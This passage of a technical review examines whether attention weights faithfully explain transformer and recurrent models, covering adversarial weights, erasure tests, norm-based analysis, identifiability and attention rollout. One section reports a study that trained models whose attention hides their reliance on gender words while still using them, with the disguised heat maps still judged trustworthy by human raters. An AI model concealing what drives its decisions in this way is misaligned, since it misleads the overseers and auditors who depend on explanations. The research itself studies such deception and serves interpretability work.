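Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained a BiLSTM that gave every hidden state the same weight. It scored 0.960 on AG News and 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 for learned weights. Learned attention hardly helped on these tasks, so showing that other weights work equally well there reveals little. They dropped both datasets but kept SST as a borderline case, with scores of 0.822 for equal weights and 0.831 for learned weights.

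Uniform weights lowered the score more on the other tasks, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia (which separates acute from chronic cases), and from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes.

#### Different random starting values

Attention weights might vary between training runs even without an adversary. To measure this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with eight different sets of random starting values. The weights were similar from run to run on SST but varied widely on Diabetes texts labelled negative. Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights for those Diabetes texts are less surprising because ordinary training can also produce very different weights.

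This result weakens the adversarial evidence but does not make the weights more dependable. If two equally good models give large weights to different words, a person who reads only one heat map might mistake an accident of training for the reason for a prediction.

#### Weights as guides for a simpler model

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights contain information that a different model can use. They trained a small MLP that processes each word without context, and combined its outputs using weights fixed in advance for each text. The table gives the F1 scores for four kinds of weights.

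| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP scored higher with the trained BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On Diabetes, it also scored higher than the BiLSTM with uniform weights, which, unlike the MLP, has access to context. Learned attention weights therefore identify words that are useful for the task, so they are not arbitrary.

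The adversarial weights came from models trained to predict like the original BiLSTM while attending to different words. They worked poorly in the MLP on every dataset except Anemia, where the adversarial model's weights had stayed closer to the original ones. The Diabetes comparison is not entirely fair, because that adversarial model had become worse at the task, with a score of 0.690. The evidence from IMDB is cleaner, because the adversarial model there scored 0.905, about the same as the original. Its weights still lowered the MLP's score to 0.700.

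Even so, a word can be useful for a task without a particular model relying on it, so this test is better evidence that attention weights locate relevant words than that they faithfully describe the BiLSTM's computation.

#### A trained adversary

The fourth test addressed the objection about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. The training loss for each text was

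$$\text{change in prediction} - \lambda \cdot \text{difference in weights}$$

and increasing $\lambda$ put more emphasis on the difference in weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this required one set of parameters to work for every text. The table gives F1 scores, with the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original weights in brackets.

| Task | Original model | Adversary with different weights | Adversary with the most different weights |
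|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.643 (0.69) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.872 (0.69) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.811 (0.65) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.885 (0.69) |

The middle column shows that complete models can have clearly different weights and nearly the same performance. Making the weights as different as possible reduced performance substantially on Diabetes and Anemia but fairly little on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had greatly exaggerated how easy it is to change the weights. But they also confirmed that it is possible for some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

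### Erasing weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. This is an easier test to pass than whether the weights explain the effect of the original words.

Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others had one layer over the words in each sentence and a final layer over the sentences. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and measured how the prediction changed.

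Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, as it should if weights reflect importance. But the difference between the two effects was often close to zero, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither erasure changed the class predicted by the recurrent models with attention over sentences. This is partly because a document often repeats the same information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

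Serrano and Smith therefore also erased weights one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few erasures. They compared four orders:

- random order
- largest attention weight first
- largest gradient first, meaning the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight
- largest product of weight and gradient first

Erasing weights in order of attention often changed the model's decision after fewer erasures than erasing them in random order, but ordering them by gradient usually took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it was sooner at least 1.6 times as often as it was later. In many models, even the better orders changed the decision only after a large share of the weights was removed, so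 the resulting explanation would be very long.

The number of erasures needed again depended heavily on the encoder. It was high for recurrent encoders, which can spread information across the whole text. In the models with attention over words, it was far lower for convolutional encoders, which combine only nearby words. Without an encoder, the number fell sharply, and attention weights ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. This matches the stronger agreement that Jain and Wallace found for the averaging encoder.

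How much the attention weights matter may also depend on how similar the hidden states are. If the hidden states are all alike, almost any weighted average of them gives the same result. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) tested two modified LSTMs designed to keep the hidden states of different words more distinct. Shuffling the attention weights changed these models' outputs significantly, but on several datasets it hardly changed an ordinary LSTM's output.

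### Models that hide what they use

In the studies so far, researchers analysed attention weights that nobody had reason to falsify. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants to hide a model's reliance on certain words, such as "she" or "Mr" in a hiring system. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

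where $A$ is the total attention weight on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when $A$ is zero and grows without limit as $A$ approaches one. For models with several heads, they applied it either to the average over the heads or to the head with the most weight on those words.

They chose tasks for which the forbidden words were useful. One was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies, using data adjusted so that gender was a strong clue. Another was to identify the gender of a biography's subject, with pronouns forbidden. In the third, each text was a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was forbidden. The table gives the results for BERT, with attention measured in the head that put the most weight on the forbidden words.

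| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: weight | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.1% | below 0.001% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| Sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | below 0.01% |

The sentiment result is the clearest. The model reached 90.7 per cent accuracy with almost no attention weight on the review, although it would have done no better than chance without using the review. The method did not always work. On the same task, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 per cent when its weight on the review dropped close to zero.

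Pruthi and colleagues found two ways their simpler models got around the penalty. The BiLSTM passed information from the forbidden words to the hidden states of neighbouring words. After training it to identify gender, the researchers set its remaining weights on pronouns to zero, and it still classified more than 99 per cent of the biographies correctly. A model without an encoder could not pass information between words, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50 per cent. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so a small weight still had a large effect.

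The method also worked on translation, the task in which attention weights had first seemed to show which words correspond between languages. In an English-to-German model, the penalty reduced the weight on the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. In some models trained on artificial sequence tasks, the weights had moved one or two positions away from the correct word.

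In a small study of how convincing the manipulated weights were, three graduate students looked at biographies with words highlighted according to the attention weights of BiLSTMs that all used gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and 0 per cent when they saw the manipulated ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated explanations at 2.67, only slightly below the 3.00 for the original ones. The manipulated weights were plausible because they still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

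Pruthi and colleagues trained these models to behave this way. With ordinary training, the gender words received about half of the BiLSTM's attention weight, so a heat map would have revealed the bias. The experiment shows that a small weight on a word is not evidence that the model ignores it, especially if the developer had a reason to make the weight small, but it does not show that attention weights usually hide what a model uses.

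### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly tested classifiers. Whether their results apply to language models depends on what caused those results.

One cause, the mixing of words before the attention layer, is at least as strong in a transformer, because every attention layer after the first receives vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. The lesson of the uniform-weights test also applies to transformers, since Hassid and colleagues' encoders usually did about as well with half of their attention patterns held constant.

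The numerical results don't transfer so easily to language models. Changing 179 weights without changing one probability is much easier than doing so without changing the probabilities of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Serrano and Smith warned that their measure, which counts changed decisions, would be too crude for language modelling or translation because almost any change might alter the top choice.

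*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, argues that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task, and that the evidence is better for grammatical tasks than for the classifiers that started the debate.

#### A mathematical comparison

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) mathematically compares explanations of a simplified transformer that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The transformer has one layer with several heads and a linear output.

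They derived exact formulas for its gradients and an approximate one for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. The linear model gives each word a coefficient, which is positive if the word pushed the prediction up. For a long text in which no word is repeated, the coefficient of the word at position $j$ is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2K} \sum_h w^h \cdot \left(a_j^h v_j^h - \tilde{a}_j^h \tilde{v}_j^h\right)$$

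where $K$ is the number of heads and $w^h$ is the part of the output layer that reads head $h$. The symbols with a tilde are the weight and value that the position would have if a placeholder replaced every word.

The attention weight $a_j^h$ is part of this formula, which is why attention and LIME sometimes agree. But the formula also includes the value and the output layer. If the output layer maps a word's value to zero, a large weight on that word has no effect. A word can also lower the prediction, which an attention weight can't show because it is never negative. In one example review, attention ranked "popular" highest, while every other method ranked a different word first. All the methods gave "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it lowered the score.

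Lopardo and colleagues conclude that methods such as LIME provide more useful information than attention weights alone. Their exact results apply only to models with one layer, and the approximation errors can accumulate in deeper models.

Researchers also disagree about whether attention should have to match such methods. Neely and colleagues, cited by Lopardo and colleagues, compared several explanation methods on a BiLSTM and a small version of BERT. They argued that agreement between methods is a valid test only if the correct explanation is known. Their argument challenges the consistency criterion, the part of Jain and Wallace's work that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted.

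#### Tests on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention without using another explanation method as the standard. They studied seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks. For each text, they averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads and kept only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest averages. They then measured how much of the original prediction score remained, and did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that kept less of the score than the chosen tokens did, so a win rate of about 50 per cent means that the chosen tokens were no better than random.

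When they deleted the remaining tokens, attention had a win rate above 60 per cent in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and below 50 per cent in four. Its win rate ranged from 44.0 per cent for GPT-2 to 94.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5, both on IMDB reviews. A gradient method fell below 50 per cent in 14 combinations, often because it gave the most importance to function words at the start of a sentence. Jain and Wallace used gradients as one of their standards for judging attention, but gradients did worse than attention on this test.

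The results also depended on how tokens were removed. Deletion leaves unnatural fragments, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing the tokens with words from other texts. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention fell from 86.4 per cent with deletion to 42.6 per cent with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it was about 77 per cent with both. The wording of the prompt also affected the win rate, which for GPT-2 on the same sentiment task was 72.7 per cent with one wording and 43.4 per cent with another.

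They also compared the highlighted tokens with those that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. In three models, they detected no relationship between how well an explanation matched human choices and how well it did on the faithfulness test, though with about 400 texts per model they could not rule out a weak one. This result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately.

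Averaging over all layers and heads may hide individual heads whose weights are more informative. The test measures whether the highlighted tokens are enough to preserve a prediction, but not how the model uses them. Its results suggest that averaged attention weights often contain some information about which tokens matter, but researchers need to check how much for each model and task.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

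Jain and Wallace disagreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter partly about facts. One question was how far the attention weights could move without changing the predictions, and training complete adversarial models gave an answer for each dataset. Another was whether learned weights are arbitrary, and the experiment with the context-free MLP gave good evidence that they are not.

The dispute over exclusivity was mostly about the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace accepted that a text may contain several sufficient reasons for a prediction, but held that a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether exclusivity matters depends on the kind of explanation wanted. If an explanation only has to be plausible, they argued, alternatives do not count against it, and it should be tested by asking people. They agreed that exclusivity is a meaningful requirement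 if the explanation has to be faithful, which is why they trained adversarial models.

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the two sides' experiments to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test rests on the assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so an explanation method should explain them similarly. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the second assumption, because their models reached similar accuracy in different ways. An adversarial model may also compute its answers differently from the original, in which case each model's weights could be faithful to its own computation even though the weights differ.

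How faithful an explanation has to be also depends on how faithfulness is defined. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find a case where the explanation fails. They therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, separately for different models, tasks and kinds of input. On Jain and Wallace's Diabetes task, for example, changing the attention weights changes the prediction when the model detects the disease, so the weights would count as more faithful in those cases than when the model does not detect it.

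## Why can a token's weight differ from what it contributes?

The tests in the 2019 dispute mostly compared attention weights with a model's final prediction, but weights and contributions can differ even within a single attention layer. A weight multiplies a value vector, whose length and direction also affect the output. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output. After the first layer, the vector at a position also carries information about more than the token a plot shows there.

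### Weight times value

A head adds $a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$ for each token $j$, so the weight $a_{ij}$ is only one factor in a token's contribution. In the three-token example, the contributions have the opposite order to the weights, even before multiplication by $W_O$.

| Token | Weight | Length of value | Length of weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
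| 2 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 5.0 | 0.450 |

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weight times the value vector, after the output matrix, instead of the weight alone. They called this norm-based analysis, because a vector's norm is its length. They applied it to the 144 heads of BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the length of the transformed values typically varied by about 22 per cent around its average. In the head with the most variation, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

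The 22 per cent variation matters because BERT's values are shortest where its weights tend to be largest. The marker that separates two passages receives very large weights in many heads, and the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its transformed value was −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker at the start of the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. As a result, the markers and punctuation contributed little despite their large weights, which fits the idea that attention sinks let a head do nothing.

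Common words also had shorter transformed values than rare ones. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this length, but only 0.06 with the word's weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly through their values, which a plot of the weights does not show.

### A test on word alignment

The BERT results show that the two measures disagree, but not which one is more useful. Translation provides an outside standard, because people can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English transformers and matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest weighted value. The table gives the alignment error rate in per cent, averaged over five training runs. An error rate of zero is a perfect match with the human alignments.

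| Decoding step used for a word | Best layer, weights | Best layer, lengths | Average layer, weights | Average layer, lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step that produces it | 47.7 | 41.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| The next step, which takes it as input | 29.8 | 25.0 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

Lengths gave fewer errors than weights in every comparison, mainly because the marker at the end of the sentence often had a large weight but a short transformed value. The best result, 25.0, was between those of two conventional alignment programs, 28.4 and 21.0.

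However, choosing the right decoding step reduced the error of the best layer much more than replacing weights with lengths did. Early layers attended to the source word corresponding to the word just received, and later layers to the one corresponding to the word about to be produced. Some errors that earlier studies attributed to noisy attention weights may therefore have come from reading the weights at the wrong step. The test also measures agreement with human judgement, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is evidence that the lengths are more plausible, not more faithful.

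### The direction of a value

Two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and their lengths don't reveal this. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of each contribution points in the direction of the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij} \tilde{v}_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \, \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \, \cos\theta_{ij}$$

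Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value after the output matrix, $o_i$ is the output after the same matrix, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between them. These contribution weights sum to one but can be negative. In the three-token example, again without an output matrix, they are 0.063, 0.282 and 0.655.

Changing the second token's value from (0, 1) to (0, −1) leaves the length of its contribution at 0.245. But that contribution now cancels most of the second component of the third token's contribution, and the second token's contribution weight becomes −0.034. Despite this small weight, setting the token's value to zero would move the output by 0.245, more than half the output's length. Contribution weights describe how the final output is made up, which is different from how it would change if a token were missing.

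Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how well the separate factors predict the contribution weights in Llama 3.1 8B. For all tokens except the first, attention weights alone explained 45 per cent of the variance. Multiplying them by length raised this to 58 per cent, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83 per cent. For the first token, which is usually a sink, attention weights explained only 8 per cent.

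Those percentages use the contribution weight as the reference, so they cannot show that it is a good measure. A removal test gives more independent evidence. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers ranked tokens by each measure, set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity. Contribution weights identified the important and unimportant tokens best at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. The main test left sink tokens in place, because removing them damages a model for other reasons. Even a small contribution can still matter. In a separate experiment, shrinking the first token's value towards zero steadily raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B, although that value is already small.

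Attention weights alone may be good enough for some practical purposes, such as choosing which tokens to keep when deleting stored keys and values to save memory. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) recommends multiplying each token's attention by the size of its value vector. But *KVCompose* (2025) tested similar scores for its own compression method and found attention alone reliable, even though the value vectors differed in size by a factor of up to about 100.

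### The residual stream and normalisation

BERT adds a layer's attention output to the residual stream, then normalises the sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended norm-based analysis to these two steps. If we hold the normalisation denominator fixed, as Golden later did, the result splits exactly into one term per token.

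They grouped the terms into a vector $c_i$ from other positions and a vector $p_i$ from the position itself, which includes both the residual stream and the head's attention to its own position. The context-mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

The table shows how its average changes, in per cent, as the calculation includes more of the layer.

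| Included in the calculation | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Lengths of the weighted values | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual stream | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Lengths, with the actual residual stream | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Lengths, residual stream and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Most of a position's new vector comes from its old one, even when an attention plot shows nearly all the weight on other positions. The attention output is short compared with the residual stream, partly because BERT gives large weights to tokens with short value vectors. This may help explain why Hassid and colleagues could hold half of an encoder's attention patterns constant with little effect on most tasks.

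Attention can matter even when the ratio is low, since a short added vector can still determine a prediction. In BERT's middle and later layers, the ratio was 19 to 30 per cent for masked words, which the model has to predict from context, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall. The figures come only from masked language models that normalise after adding the attention output. Most current language models normalise before attention, so their ratios could differ.

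### Different weights with the same output

Suppose an analyst changes each weight of one query by an amount $\delta_j$. The head's output stays the same, and the weights still sum to one, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

If a value vector has $d_v$ components, these are $d_v + 1$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, where $n$ is the number of tokens available to the query. When $n$ is greater than $d_v + 1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so nonzero solutions always exist. The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax weights are all positive, so adding a small enough multiple of any solution keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights can therefore produce the same output.

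The running example has three tokens and two-component values, so $n$ equals $d_v + 1$ and only one set of weights gives its output. If we add a fourth token with the value (2, 2), halfway between the values of the second and third, different sets of weights can give the same output, because we can move weight from the fourth token to those two in equal parts without changing the output.

| Token | Value | First set | Second set | Third set |
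|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3 | (4, 3) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Output | | (1.04, 1.10) | (1.04, 1.10) | (1.04, 1.10) |

Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved this result for transformer heads in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They called such weights not identifiable, meaning that the head's output does not determine them. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so the result applies to texts of more than 65 tokens. At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, the weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output.

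Approximate cancellation may be possible in shorter texts. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) found that in most final-layer heads of a pretrained model, fewer than half of the available dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the values. Changes to the weights that cancel within those dimensions would alter the output only slightly. However, a head that gives almost all its weight to one token allows little scope for such changes, because the other weights are too small to fall much further.

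Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. If a key has $d_k$ components, every row of the table of scores for a text is a combination of at most $d_k$ rows, so a head cannot produce many of the alternative attention patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter had similarly objected to adversarial weights that no model had produced. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggested, but still not generally unique. Shorter keys or longer values make alternatives harder to find, and the paper's modified models performed about as well as ordinary ones on ten text classification datasets.

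Anyone can inspect a model's computation and see exactly which weights it used. But later layers receive only the head's output, so if two sets of weights give the same output, nothing later in the model can depend on which set the head used.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that cancels in the values. They call the remainder effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, describe how to compute it. A standard matrix decomposition of the values gives perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that span all the combinations of weights with an output of zero. For one query's weights $a$, the effective weights are

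$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{m=1}^{k} (a \cdot u_m)\, u_m$$

In the four-token example, all three sets of weights have the same effective weights: −0.013, 0.222, 0.164 and 0.193. The first token's weight of 0.40 drops to nearly zero because its value is close to zero. The effective weights sum to only 0.57 and one of them is negative, so they are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps them non-negative and makes them sum to one.

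Sun and Marasović compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT on five English tasks, using an image classifier to sort the attention patterns by shape. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, switching from ordinary to effective attention reduced the share of vertical stripes, which usually mean attention to markers, from 27.9 to 11.5 per cent. The share of patterns with blocks of attention within each sentence rose from 4.5 to 32.6 per cent. On sentiment classification, vertical patterns fell only from 17.6 to 14.6 per cent. Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention gives a better view of the linguistic features a model uses. However, the classifier had learned from ordinary attention patterns, so it may be less accurate on effective ones.

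Effective attention and norm-based analysis both give separators and punctuation less importance than their raw weights do. The marker at the start of the text kept its large weights under effective attention in Sun and Marasović's results, but contributed little under norm-based analysis in Kobayashi and colleagues'. Brunner and colleagues found no difference between ordinary and effective attention in BERT for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, where no combination of weights cancels exactly. In such short texts, effective attention therefore leaves a token with a tiny value at its full weight, while norm-based analysis would still reduce its importance. Effective attention also roughly doubled the time needed to evaluate BERT.

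### What a position holds in later layers

Brunner and colleagues tested how much of the original token remains at a position after earlier layers have mixed in other tokens. For each layer of BERT, they trained a linear map from the vector at a position back to its input embedding, then picked the closest embedding in the same text. Even in the last layer, this method identified 93 per cent of tokens correctly.

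They also used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token affected the vector at a position. The median share from the input token at that same position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share at 30 per cent of positions.

These results are compatible because a vector can keep enough information to identify its token even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. The identification test was also fairly easy, because the method had only 26 to 92 tokens to choose from in each text, and the input embeddings included position information that could help it.

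The estimate of 30.6 per cent after one layer can be consistent with the context-mixing ratio, which leaves most of a vector to its own position, because the two methods combine contributions differently. The gradient method adds up the sizes of the separate effects, while the mixing ratio first adds the vectors from other positions, which can partly cancel. Suppose 57 other tokens each contribute a vector 0.04 times as long as the position's own, all at right angles to one another. The token's own share of the summed lengths is then 30 per cent, but the context-mixing ratio is only 23 per cent, which leaves 77 per cent to the token's own position. The two figures could also differ because the gradient estimate includes the MLP layer and each token's effect on the attention scores.

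In larger language models, some tokens' vectors lose more information about the original token than others. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to predict the current and neighbouring tokens from vectors in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a useful meaning here. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces information about the fragments with a representation of the whole word. If so, a large weight on "astern" in a later layer may be a weight on "northeastern". The classifiers detect only information that a linear map can extract,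 so information about the original tokens may still be present in another form.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to study how models represent abstract relations, such as a Labradoodle being a dog, by examining the attention between the two words. They abandoned this approach after testing its assumption that each position still represents its word. By the middle layers, the vectors had become much less similar to their original embeddings. Attention plots also still looked linguistically meaningful after they shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the scores.

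The results on perturbed models are a good reason not to trust a plot just because it looks sensible, although Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for them. The drop in similarity is weaker evidence that a position no longer represents its word, because a vector can change direction and keep the same information. In BERT, direct comparison with the input embeddings also became less accurate in later layers, but Brunner and colleagues' trained map still recovered most tokens.

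## Can weights from many layers be combined to trace an output back to the input?

Positions in later layers hold information from many tokens, so tracing an output to the input tokens it depends on requires following the information back through every earlier layer. The simplest methods multiply attention patterns together. Others also account for the values, the MLP layers or how the weights are computed, and a recent method learns from experiments how much each head's weights should count.

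### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. They average the patterns of all the heads in a layer into one table $A$. The residual stream also carries each position's old vector forward, so they mix $A$ equally with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position gives all its weight to itself. Rollout is the product of these mixtures over all $L$ layers:

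$$R = \frac{A_L + I}{2} \cdots \frac{A_2 + I}{2} \cdot \frac{A_1 + I}{2}$$

Each row of $R$ gives the shares of the input tokens at one position after the last layer.

For example, take a decoder with two layers and a text of two tokens. The first token can attend only to itself. The second gives the first a weight of 0.5 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2. The product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.325 & 0.675 \end{pmatrix}$$

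so rollout assigns the first token 0.325 of the second position's final vector. Information from the first token can move across in layer 1 and stay there, which contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, or move across in layer 2, which contributes 0.1.

Without the identity matrix, the result would be 0.6, so the assumption about the residual stream nearly halves it. The equal mixture is a convention rather than a measured value, and Kobayashi and colleagues' figures for BERT suggest that it gives other positions too large a share.

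### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same mixed weights as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final position without exceeding any capacity. In the example, 0.1 can flow from the first token through the second layer's direct connection and 0.25 through the first layer's, for a score of 0.35. The second token's score is 0.75. The method calculates each flow separately, so the scores are not shares of a total, and here they sum to 1.10.

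Flow is also much slower than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by 16 for flow.

They tested both methods on a small six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the results with two reference measures, the change in the prediction when each token in turn was replaced with a placeholder, and the gradient. They also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews. The table gives rank correlations for the last layer.

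| Task and reference measure | Attention weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, replacing tokens | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Film reviews, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow agreed with the replacement measure clearly better than last-layer weights did for verb number, but only slightly better for film reviews. Even for verb number, the first layer's ordinary attention weights had a correlation of 0.69 with the replacement measure, almost as high as rollout over all six layers.

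### What rollout leaves out

Rollout ignores the value vectors, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector counts as important. It also ignores what the MLP layers do with the information that attention collects, and it cannot show that a token made the output less likely.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that rollout gives the same result whichever output it is used to explain. For an image of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is identical to the map for "dog". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as describing propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the hidden states.

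Abnar and Zuidema themselves pointed out a further problem with decoders. Every later position can see the early tokens, so repeated multiplication shifts weight towards them. If the second token's attention weight on the first in the example were 0.2 in each of 24 layers, rollout would assign the first token 0.92. Attention sinks make this bias worse.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score, or logit, of one chosen output and divides it among the components of each earlier layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the contributions in every layer should sum to that logit. The division is simple for a linear layer. If a number is the sum of 4 and 2, the 4 receives two thirds of the number's relevance and the 2 receives one third.

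Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The standard rule gives the full relevance to each factor, so the total doubles. This is the double counting that Edin and colleagues described. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of the two factors so that the total in each layer stays at one. They then build a table for each layer:

$$\bar{A} = I + \text{mean}_h \big( \nabla A^h \odot R^h \big)^+$$

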